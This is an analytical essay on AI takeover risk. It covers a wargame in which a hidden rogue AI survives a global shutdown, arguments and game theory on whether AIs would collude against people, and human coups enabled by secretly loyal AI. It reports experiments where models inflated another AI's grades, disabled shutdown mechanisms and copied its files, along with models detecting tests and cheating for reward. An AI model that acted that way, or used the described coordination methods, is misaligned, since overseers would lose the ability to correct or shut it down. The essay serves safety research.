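In a Washington exercise that used *AI 2027* as its starting point, people unplugged every server in the world and still lost to an AI hiding on a few computers. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. One of them described the exercise in April 2026, about a year after it took place.

At the end, most of the players agreed that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, by manipulating people, by hacking, or in some way they hadn't thought of, though they didn't see this happen. The player who wrote about the game noticed afterwards that the shutdown had also removed every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue.

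To defend against a rogue AI, people might allow only AIs that follow simple orders in predictable ways, such as an order to shoot a particular robot, but these may be too slow and limited to beat it. Or they might hand the whole defence to AIs that act faster than any person can follow, and lose much of the control they were trying to protect. It is also unclear when they could stop building stronger defenders and giving them more power, since another rogue might always be hiding somewhere.

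An exercise like this is good at revealing mistakes people could make under pressure. Switching everything off is an obvious response to a rogue AI, and experienced people chose it without making sure they still had any AI defenders. Governments could learn from that, for example by deciding in advance which systems to keep running and how to check that the rogue hasn't tampered with them.

But one game isn't enough to estimate how likely people are to lose. Nobody ran a second game in which the players kept their other AIs, so we don't know whether those AIs would have caught the rogue or joined it. The result also depends on the players' opinion of what a superintelligence could do while running on a few computers. Buterin would presumably dispute that opinion, since the game started from the scenario he was criticising. A moderately superhuman AI in the same position would have far fewer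 options, and would have to find money and hardware with every server off.

Some kinds of defence also involve a less stark choice between weak defenders and powerful ones. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves, which means making people and computers harder to harm so that nobody has to find every attacker. Hunting a hidden AI across the world's computers probably requires giving other AIs a great deal of power, but cleaning the air in a school doesn't. Even if an AI designed the air filter, people can test whether it works and keep using it after switching the AI off.

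## Would AI systems side with one another against people?

People can rely on AI guards only if the guards would keep working for them rather than join a rogue AI. If most of the guards changed sides, the systems people had added for protection would strengthen the attack.

Holden Karnofsky questions the expectation that the AIs of many companies and governments would balance one another's power. He argues that if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to coordinate against us, it makes no difference how many owners they have. Only the total number and resources of the AIs, compared with those of people, would then matter. This is hard to dispute, but his argument assumes that the AIs are willing to coordinate, and other writers disagree about whether they would be.

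### Reasons to expect an alliance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, thinks it would be arrogant to expect superintelligent AIs not to side with one another against people. He imagines 20 entities much smarter than we are, all of which do better by cooperating with one another than by betraying one another. We could reward betrayal, but they would have every reason to look for a way around our scheme, and they would be better at looking than we are. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have a proof, and he accepts that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate.

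*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page that accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, compares such a setup to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. At first the sociopaths are split into warring factions, which helps the children, and the children can pay informers from a chest of treasure. This works until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

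Both arguments are about AIs far more capable than people. Yudkowsky concedes that we might get weaker AIs not to cooperate with one another, but says they wouldn't save us from the stronger ones that somebody would build a few months later. So he gives us little reason to expect moderately superhuman AIs to conspire, but a reason not to depend on their disunity for long.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AIs with different aims would share an obstacle, human control, and could all benefit from ending it. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it. Either would stop the AI from getting what it wants, whatever that is.

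AI systems wouldn't have to like each other to cooperate against people. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives the example of colonial powers that fought each other for centuries but still cooperated in enslaving native peoples. It attributes this cooperation to how often the parties talk. In its main story, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in a small tribe's territory, and a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. But the two nations' envoys meet each other far more often than either meets him. They use his offer as a bargaining chip in their own disputes, the nation he meant to betray makes a better offer, and the two nations agree to cheat the tribe. People would be in the tribe's position, because AIs could exchange thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read one.

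The conquests of Mexico and Peru partly support this. The Spaniards fought among themselves and won anyway, so we can't count on quarrels between AIs to protect us. But the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés defeat their enemies, and the Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed. A weaker AI that helps a stronger one overthrow us likewise has no guarantee of a share afterwards, and it may be safer under people than under its former ally.

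One reader of the "common-sense case" thought the AIs would divide into two camps. AIs that care at least partly about people would unite around that concern, much as the Allies united around democracy in the Second World War. The selfish ones would then form an opposing coalition out of necessity. This is plausible if many AIs care about us, but if one training method produced them all, one camp may be nearly empty.

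In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AIs could collude without being programmed to. If two AIs can reach their goals more easily by working together against people, it is rational for them to do so. AIs may also find collusion easier than people do, because they can communicate quickly and might be able to examine one another's workings. Bengio and colleagues single out copies of the same AI, and an AI and its improved versions, because these may have the same goals from the start. Copies with the same goals are already one agent by Carlsmith's rule, so they don't need to form an alliance.

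### How could AIs trust one another?

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two criminals may both confess even though both would gain by staying silent, because neither can rely on the other. Suppose two AIs planning a revolt promise to help each other. Each gets 3 points if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each AI does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by keeping it.

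Human criminals have trouble escaping this because they can't read each other's minds, but a computer program can read another program before acting. Suppose each AI is a short program that keeps its promise if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise breaks it. Two copies of this program will find that their texts match and get 3 each. If one owner replaces their copy with a program written to cheat, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy breaks its promise and the cheating program gets 1 at most. Neither owner gains by switching programs. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*, and it makes cooperation stable even though the two programs meet only once and no court enforces the deal.

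The rule is too strict for most purposes, since a single extra comma would prevent cooperation. A more flexible program keeps its promise if it can prove, from the other's text, that the other will keep its promise too. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. They can do this even if different people wrote them in different styles.

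Today's AIs are neural networks, not programs of this kind. A neural network consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can prove from those numbers how the network will behave in a new situation. An AI would have to be able to prove this about another AI before it could rely on a proof, and there is no sign that being somewhat cleverer than the best people would be enough.

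The crude rule about identical texts works better, because a computer can easily check whether two networks contain the same numbers. But even identical networks can behave differently if they have different instructions or memories. An AI would also need to know that the numbers it checked were the ones the other AI was running on. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face signed their messages cryptographically, but a signature shows only who sent a promise, and the sender could still break it.

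An AI might settle for testing its proposed partner. It could run a copy of the partner thousands of times and see how often the copy keeps its word, much as human investigators could with a captured copy. In both cases, the copy might recognise the test.

The "common-sense case" describes a more ambitious agreement. The AIs would jointly build a new AI whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own, then hand it everything they had so that none of them could cheat the others later. People couldn't join because they wouldn't know how to write down their own values or check that the new AI had them. But the AIs could make this agreement only if they knew how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers want. Otherwise, each would have to fear that the new AI would betray it, just as people fear that AIs will betray them.

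Plotters can also make *conditional commitments*, such as "I will act if ten others promise to act too," so that none of them has to act alone. The first to make such an offer still takes a risk, because whoever receives it may be an informer.

### Can people make a conspiracy harder?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, complains that people treat collusion among advanced AIs as inevitable without explicitly arguing for it. He thinks whether AIs can collude depends on their circumstances, many of which people can choose.

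Drexler says collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, meet repeatedly, watch what the others do, and succeed even if some drop out. People can arrange the opposite conditions by using many AIs with different histories and opposing jobs, restricting what each can send to the others, and giving each one a single decision to make with no memory of earlier ones. They can also have several AIs propose answers and others look for faults, so that one honest critic is enough to expose a deception. Companies would have reason to do some of this anyway, because independent criticism also produces better answers.

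Suppose a plot needs 20 AIs and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If all 20 are copies that reason the same way, they may all report it or all stay silent, so the chance stays close to 5%. In this example, adding AIs that reason differently would raise the chance of a report much more than adding copies.

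Commenters raised several objections to Drexler's argument. Copies of one model might have no reason to betray one another. Companies make money by connecting AIs to the internet, where restricting their communication is difficult. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may be less diverse than they seem. One commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that he claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, which can't be refuted by examples of arrangements that don't.

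He is right about the logic, but the arrangements he describes are for systems that answer questions, which can work without remembering earlier work or knowing what other systems are doing. A company's AI agents often need a memory, shared files and a way to talk to one another, which are the conditions he wants to avoid. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents in its July test isolated, but the agents built a message board. So his methods may help people get honest scientific advice from AIs they don't trust, and still not work for the agents that run an office.

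Drexler also answered Yudkowsky's point about the stronger AIs that come later. People could use the weaker, restricted systems to design defences and test them against simulated attacks, and then build those defences. The weaker AIs wouldn't have to defeat a stronger one in a fight, but people would have to finish the work before a stronger one appeared.

### When would an AI join a revolt?

An AI that could join a revolt would have to weigh what it might win against what it already has. Let p be the chance that the revolt succeeds, S the value to the AI of success, F the value of failure, and C the value of continuing to cooperate with people. The AI joins if

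pS + (1 − p)F > C

which, as long as S is greater than F, is the same as

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose a successful revolt is worth 0.6 to the AI, on a scale where 1 means getting everything it wants, because it would have to share with its allies. A failed revolt is worth 0. If cooperating with people is worth 0.3, the AI joins the revolt only if the chance of success is above 50%. If people raise the value of cooperation to 0.45, the chance must be above 75%. The table shows some other cases.

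| Situation | S | F | C | The AI joins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 50% |
| People offer more for cooperation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 75% |
| People punish failed rebels | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 67% |
| The AI expects people to replace it soon | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Twice as many allies share the winnings | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | It never joins |

These numbers are invented, but they show what each side could try to change. The AI is most dangerous in the row where it expects people to replace it, because it then has almost nothing to lose. Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest that an AI might accept a higher risk of discovery if it knew that people were about to shut it down. The threat of punishment does little to deter an AI in this position. If people are going to switch it off whatever it does, C equals F, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.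 Salib and Goldstein use a similar argument against trying to control AIs with legal penalties alone.

The chance of success also depends on how many others join. Suppose, for simplicity, that p is equal to the share of AIs that take part. An AI that needs a 50% chance of success will join only if it expects more than half of the others to do so. The same group of AIs could therefore all rebel or all stay loyal, depending on what each expects the rest to do. The soldiers in Singh's account of coups face the same choice. Raising C to 0.45 means that an AI must expect more than three-quarters of the others to join, so a rumour or a small early success is less likely to start a revolt.

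Salib and Goldstein want to raise C by law. They think people and AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to permanently disable or destroy the other, even though the fight would do both great harm. A promise not to switch AIs off wouldn't solve this, because nobody could be sure that people would keep it as AIs grew more powerful. A treaty against destroying each other wouldn't work either, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue over the breach.

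Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then agree to develop a cancer treatment in return for computing time to use on its own projects. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. If humans and AIs expected to make billions of such deals, peace would be worth much more to both than a victory that ended the trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this may be why countries that trade heavily with each other are less likely to go to war. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, so trade does not guarantee peace.

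For the plan to work, people must keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, even if AIs became better at every valuable task. An AI might need one minute for a job that takes a person an hour. If it could earn $50 in that minute by doing something else, it would be $30 better off paying a person $20 to do the job. The argument's weakness is that trade must also be worth more to the AI than taking what people own. People use land and electricity that an AI might want for computers, and those resources could be worth far more to it than people's work.

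Property could also make a revolt more likely to succeed. For example, an AI might value cooperation at 0.3 and stay loyal because it gives a revolt only a 40% chance of success. If people then let it own businesses and hardware, the value of cooperation might rise to 0.45 and its chance of winning to 80%. A revolt would now be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 75%, so the AI would rebel, even though it was better off under human rule than before. Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights wouldn't rule out a catastrophe, and they also discuss imposing legal duties on AIs.

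Whether an AI would join a revolt depends largely on how ambitious it is. One that would be nearly satisfied with a modest amount of computing time has little reason to take the risk. If it wants as much of the universe as it can get, anything we could offer is tiny by comparison. If it values a successful revolt at 1 (S), a failed one at 0 (F) and cooperating with us at 0.01 (C), it would join any revolt with more than a 1% chance of success. We couldn't offer it enough to keep it loyal, but we could still try to keep its chance of success very low.

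### Models that protect other models

Nobody has watched AIs decide whether to revolt, but researchers have tested whether one AI will protect another from people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments on eight leading models (GPT-5.2, two versions each of Gemini 3 and Claude, and three Chinese models). Each model worked for a fictional company and had to grade another AI or look after the files that contained it. If the model did its job properly, the company would shut the other AI down. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown. The model learned from the company's records or its own memory how well the two had worked together before.

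All eight models sometimes protected another AI from being shut down. They gave it better marks than it deserved, turned off the mechanism that would shut it down, or copied its files to another computer. They did this more often for an AI that had been cooperative, but also for some that had not. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash turned off the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other AI, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied the files in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted openly, refusing to do work that would lead to the shutdown, calling the shutdown unethical, and asking for an appeals process.

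Having another AI present also made models more likely to protect themselves. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time with another AI and 1% without one.

A later experiment makes it less likely that these results show solidarity among AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models and again found that they favoured the other AI, especially if it had been a good colleague. The researchers then replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. Across the four models tested, they found no significant difference in how strongly the models protected the person and the AI. The models seem to have been reluctant to harm a colleague, whether human or AI.

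This is good news about the models' motives, because the same reluctance might make a model unwilling to help a rogue AI hurt people. It is less comforting if we want one AI to guard another, because an AI that won't report another's failures is an unreliable guard, whether its reason is loyalty or kindness. The experiments don't show what an AI guard would do if the other AI were attacking people, since the AIs at risk of shutdown had mostly just done their work badly.

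The exact percentages are also unreliable. The replication's figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and when the original researchers reran that model with the same set-up, they too got different results. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. The wording of a scenario can also affect how a model behaves. Earlier studies had found that models would scheme to save themselves, but Kahn mentions Google DeepMind research in which this behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions no longer emphasised the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the original study of models protecting one another, says that her team's instructions contained no such language, but she doesn't know why the models behaved as they did. They may have been playing a role or imitating stories.

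It is also unclear whether the behaviour will grow as AIs improve. In *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected other AIs less than smaller ones did, though not at every step. More time to reason made Gemini more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. The researchers also tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. The combined rate of misbehaviour barely changed, but measuring only how often the model copied the other AI's files would have suggested that training had nearly solved the problem. Copying became rarer, while behaving well only under observation became more common.

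### Making the same mistakes

AIs could also fail us together without any sympathy for one another, if guards from several companies shared a blind spot.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared the answers of hundreds of models on standard tests. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time, which is not very surprising. But two models with no publicly known connection, from Google and a company called Writer, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, introduced another measure of similarity and reached the conclusion in its title.

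*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the practical effect. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On a question with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would match about a third of the time. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models was correct on only 84.3%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that answered correctly were often outvoted.

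This suggests letting any one guard raise an alarm, as Drexler's critics can, rather than having the guards vote. With 15 guards, that would catch much more but also cause more false alarms, which people would have to investigate.

Models giving the same wrong answer about Colombian law is weak evidence that they share a hostile goal. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that also fools many people. The studies do show that models from different companies may vary less than a customer expects. If similar training can give models the same mistaken beliefs, it might also give them similar unwanted goals, but these tests didn't measure goals.

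### AI sellers that keep prices high

Economists have studied a milder form of cooperation between AIs for several years. Competing sellers would all earn more if they kept their prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Human sellers often need a secret meeting to agree on prices, which is illegal in most countries, but AI sellers may be able to keep prices high without one.

Fish and colleagues say they were the first to test whether language models collude on prices, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Their AI sellers reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI-run firms divided up markets without communicating directly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in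 which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair started using pricing software, but not when only one did.

High prices can last without an agreement if each seller expects the other to punish a price cut. Suppose a seller earns K in each period while both keep prices high. It can earn D once by undercutting its rival, but after that the rival cuts prices too, and both earn only N. Let δ (delta) be the value the seller places on next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping prices high pays if

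δ ≥ (D − K) / (D − N)

If K is 10, D is 14 and N is 6, the seller keeps its price up if it values next period's profit at least half as much as today's. Otherwise, it takes the quick profit.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the sellers differ. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each received figures for its own price, sales and profit, but no explanation of how customers would react to prices. The researchers made sellers patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

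| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Two impatient sellers | about 0% |
| One patient and one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One AI seller and one simpler learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program kept learning |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
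| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Most of these results support Drexler. Differences in patience, information or design weakened cooperation, and it almost disappeared with five sellers. But more variety didn't always reduce collusion. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on a high price, but the price they reached was higher. A difference in ability didn't help customers either, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. This is a little worrying, since a rogue AI and the AIs it might recruit would often differ in ability. Keppo and colleagues also found that AI sellers responded to explicit instructions not to collude.

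Each of these sellers had orders to make money and did so at the customers' expense, so they weren't colluding against their owners. The experiments are better evidence that AIs can coordinate without exchanging messages than that they would want to do so against us.

Sellers also have an advantage over rebels because they set prices repeatedly, so each can learn how the other behaves, and a betrayal costs only some profit. AIs planning a revolt may get only one attempt. They could prepare by first doing each other small favours and seeing who keeps quiet, as human plotters often do. It therefore makes sense for people watching for a conspiracy to take those favours seriously, even when each one does no harm.

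## Would a takeover by an AI be worse than one by a small group of people?

A small group of people could also use a capable AI to seize power. Its members would supply the ambition, and perhaps some official authority, while the AI did work that once took thousands of supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this in *AI-enabled coups*, where they consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI would be at the upper end of what we have called moderately superhuman, or beyond it.

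### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Coup plotters normally depend on soldiers, who can refuse an order or, as Singh argues, wait to see what everyone else does. *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI could remove this dependence.

AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army under pressure from a rival country replaces its soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their makers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but don't settle which comes first. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out, although nobody who bought them was planning a coup. The same could happen in government offices, where AIs would replace the civil servants who now question or leak improper instructions. Strikes would also lose much of their force, and after the coup the ruler could replace even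 the people who had helped him.

An AI could also be secretly loyal, seeming to serve the public while working for somebody else. The person most likely to arrange this is the head of a leading AI company whose AIs have already replaced its engineers. He could tell those AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until the army bought weapons designed by AIs that were loyal to him. Researchers have already produced "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But today's models deceive people in basic ways that are easy to discover, and for now it would be very difficult to give a well-known model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

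A few executives or officials with exclusive access to the best AI might be able to seize power even if the army used no robots. They could have AI design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no workers to alert the press. They could also use it to help with an ordinary coup. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. If Singh is right about what soldiers respond to, this could work better than capturing a radio station.

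If each person a plot needs has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing it, a plot that needs 200 people escapes exposure only about 2% of the time, while one that needs five escapes about 90% of the time. By reducing the number of people needed, AI could make a coup much easier to organise without making its leaders any cleverer or more popular.

The plotters might also be wrong about whom the AI serves. A coup that relied on a secretly misaligned AI could succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself.

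### The case that people would be worse

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares what humans and AIs would do with the world if they took over. Davidson calls the paper a rough research note and leans towards thinking an AI would be less bad.

Davidson begins by comparing the average person with the average AI. Evolution often favored people who were selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and everyday life sometimes still rewards this. AI developers reward their models for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch them far more closely than a society can watch its citizens. He thinks the models of early 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

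But the AIs and people who would take over are unrepresentative of their groups. Suppose we score every AI and person by how good the world would be if they ruled it, and the average person scores 0 and the average AI scores 1. We know much less about what future AIs will want, so suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1 for people. If only those who score below −2 would seize power given the chance, about 2% of people and 16% of AIs would do so. On average, those people score −2.4 and those AIs score −3.6. In this example, the AIs that would take over are therefore worse than the people who would, even though the average AI is better than the average person.

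Davidson draws a graph with this pattern and then decides it isn't quite right. He thinks whether somebody seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good their long-term aims are. An AI might want a good future for everyone and take control to bring it about. We can describe the link between bad aims and seizing power with a correlation, which is 1 if bad aims completely determine who seizes power and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table keeps the same invented scores, and the same 2% of people and 16% of AIs.

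| Correlation between bad aims and seizing power | Average score of people who seize power | Average score of AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AIs score better than the people once the correlation falls below about 0.45. The correlation may also be higher for people than for AIs. Davidson thinks that anyone who seized power for a small group would probably be self-obsessed and ruthless, and that people are more likely than AIs to be cruel out of sadism or revenge. With a correlation of 0.8 for people and 0.5 for AIs, the people would score −1.9 and the AIs −1.3.

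He also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. Some of the worst things rulers do are ways of getting or keeping power, so a dictator who felt completely secure might behave better. And if an AI has taken over, at least part of its training failed. Its makers probably tried to give it good values as well as a willingness to accept human control, and since they failed to make it accept control, they may also have failed to give it good values.

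Future AIs may also be less kind than current ones. Davidson expects developers to train them mostly on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as writing software. This would reward steady progress, careful use of resources and a strong desire to solve hard problems. These traits are useful in an engineer, but they might lead an AI ruler to fill the future with things of no value to people. He suggests training an AI software engineer in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them.

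Davidson puts great weight on competence. He thinks an AI able to take over would be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make. Competence seems less important for our comparison because, as he admits, a human who had seized power with AI could ask it for advice.

### The case that an AI would be worse

If victorious AIs pursued whatever goals they happened to have, as Karnofsky expects, those goals might not include people. Human rulers at least want some familiar things, many of which require other people.

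Readers developed this argument in the comments on an earlier version of Davidson's note, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. One pointed out that a human ruler has to sleep, wants love and approval, and has a single body that others can harm. The ruler will also die, and the heirs may be kinder. Another thought that once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people, even if they only want those people to cower in fear, so a ruler who killed everybody couldn't have it.

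Other commenters replied that these restraints might disappear once the ruler had advanced AI, which could protect the ruler from assassins and perhaps even old age. Past dictators spared many people partly because they needed soldiers, workers and allies. One commenter thought that if Hitler could have replaced anyone he wanted to, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. AI companions might also be friendlier and more entertaining than human ones, so even a lonely tyrant would have little need for other people.

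This is a good reason not to judge future dictators by past ones, but it is strongest for AI that is far more than moderately superhuman. A human ruler with a less advanced AI would still grow old and need people for much of the physical work. An AI ruler at that level would need them too, as Ricón observed. The two rulers might therefore differ less in how they treat people until robots take over that work. After that, a human ruler might still want company, but an AI might have no reason to keep anyone alive.

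Much also depends on how hard it is to give an AI good values. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over would probably have picked up most of the values its makers intended, and might rule quite well. If it is very hard, powerful AIs will have more or less arbitrary goals whether they take over or not. Some of Davidson's critics think it is very hard, so they disagree with him more about AI training than about the character of dictators.

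### Extinction, tyranny or a poor future

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough guesses: if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, extinction would be about 25% likely, and on average about half of the people now alive would die.

The note attributes about 15 percentage points of that 25% to industrial growth, about 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people, and about 5 to deaths during the takeover itself. AIs that cared nothing for people would probably kill them as a side effect of building factories and power plants, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay the building by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. An AI that cared about people only slightly might therefore spare them, though possibly in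 a shelter on a ruined planet.

Deaths during the takeover are probably the most relevant to a moderately superhuman AI. Redwood Research thinks a weaker AI is likely to kill a larger share of humanity, because it would be less confident of winning otherwise. It might also kill many people in a failed attempt. But killing fewer people could help it keep human allies.

These guesses depend heavily on whether AIs would have any reason to keep people alive. The note gives about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight one, including the possibility that someone else, such as an alien civilisation they might one day meet, would reward them for it. One commenter who shared many of the note's intuitions put that chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely. No existing evidence can show which estimate is closer to the truth.

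To compare the two takeovers, we also have to decide how bad each outcome is. Extinction leaves nobody to recover. In a permanent tyranny, people survive but suffer under a ruler they can never remove. A third outcome is a bad future that might still improve, for example if the ruler becomes less harsh or passes power to someone better.

Suppose an AI takeover has a 25% chance of leading to extinction, a 25% chance of permanent tyranny and a 50% chance of a poor future. Suppose the chances for a human takeover are 5%, 50% and 45%. If extinction counts as 100 units of harm and a poor future as 20, which takeover is worse depends on how we score tyranny.

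| Harm from permanent tyranny | Average harm from an AI takeover | Average harm from a human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 39 |
| 84 | 56 | 56 |
| 150 | 72.5 | 89 |

All of these numbers are invented except the 25% chance of extinction, which comes from Redwood Research. Given these numbers, someone who thinks permanent tyranny is less than 84% as bad as extinction should consider an AI takeover worse than a human one, and someone who puts it above 84% should consider the human takeover worse.

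One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought almost nothing was as bad as extinction, because people living under a tyrant still have a chance of something better. This argument is strong if the tyranny might end. But *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human ruler could use AI to preserve the regime and its goals far into the future, and a cruel regime that never ended could be worse than extinction. Davidson is concerned mainly with how well the winner would use the universe's resources in the long run, so someone who mostly wants their children to survive could accept all his claims about AI and still prefer a human dictator.

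### What current models can tell us

Davidson's argument starts from how well AI models behave, but some commenters on LessWrong doubted that good behaviour reveals much about a model's values. One argued that models act nicely because people train and instruct them to, and that the same model can play a villain if somebody asks it to. Another answered that if a model keeps up a character in every relevant situation, that is its character. This is reasonable for situations we have seen, but nobody has seen how a model behaves after taking control of the world, and it would be hard to test convincingly.

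Evidence from 2026 makes the good behaviour harder to interpret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that leading AI systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Its sources include OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. The paper also mentions examples of AIs deceiving people and of AIs knowingly breaking rules to get a reward, including the July attack on Hugging Face.

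That attack weakens one of Davidson's main assumptions, that developers will mostly reward good behaviour and notice bad behaviour. OpenAI found afterwards that it had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating, and the agents were persistent in much the same way as the future AIs that worried Davidson.

But the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of enjoying the harm they did. If a more powerful AI with a similar character took over, we should probably worry more about it killing people who were in its way than about deliberate cruelty. The 2026 evidence therefore makes an AI takeover look worse to people who mainly fear extinction, and matters less to people who mainly fear a vengeful tyrant.

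The evidence is still indirect, because no AI has ever ruled anyone. We have plenty of evidence about human rulers, many of whom did terrible things, but they all needed supporters, and an AI might not.

### Measures that affect both risks

Some precautions that make a takeover by an AI less likely make a takeover by a small group of people more likely. For example, a government might put all its most advanced AI work into one well-guarded project. Fewer developers would then be competing to release AI before it was safe, but a few officials would have exclusive access to the country's most capable AI.

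Suppose centralising AI development lowered the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% and raised the chance of a human takeover from 2% to 8%. The first risk falls by four percentage points and the second rises by six, so centralising would be worthwhile only if an AI takeover were more than 1.5 times as bad as a human one. In the first row of the table above, it is only about 1.2 times as bad. *AI-enabled coups* recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and protecting any central project against a coup from within.

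An AI that does whatever its operators want is unlikely to rebel, but it is also the ideal tool for a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment methods probably increase the risk of human misuse, though they think better methods could in principle avoid this.

Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are expected to. The AI would then have to decide which orders were legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which a president and a court disagreed. Such training would make a coup harder, but it would also give a misaligned AI more freedom to disobey people.

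An international race to build advanced AI could make both kinds of takeover more likely. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay well ahead of its rivals, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues find that fear reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. They warn that racing would leave less time for safety research and make it harder to cooperate on safety.

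The dangers Rendall and colleagues list are falling behind a rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. Officials who think falling behind is worse than losing control may accept a large risk of losing control in order to win. Rendall and colleagues add that it isn't clear China is racing, though it might start if it believed the United States was.

Other measures reduce both risks. An audit for hidden aims in an AI might discover a secret loyalty to the head of a company, or a plan of the AI's own. Good computer security makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model and for the model to escape. If it also applies to senior executives, it limits what they can do in secret. Armed forces can buy AI from several independent suppliers so that a single model with a hidden loyalty doesn't control every weapon. This protects them less if all the suppliers' models share a flaw.

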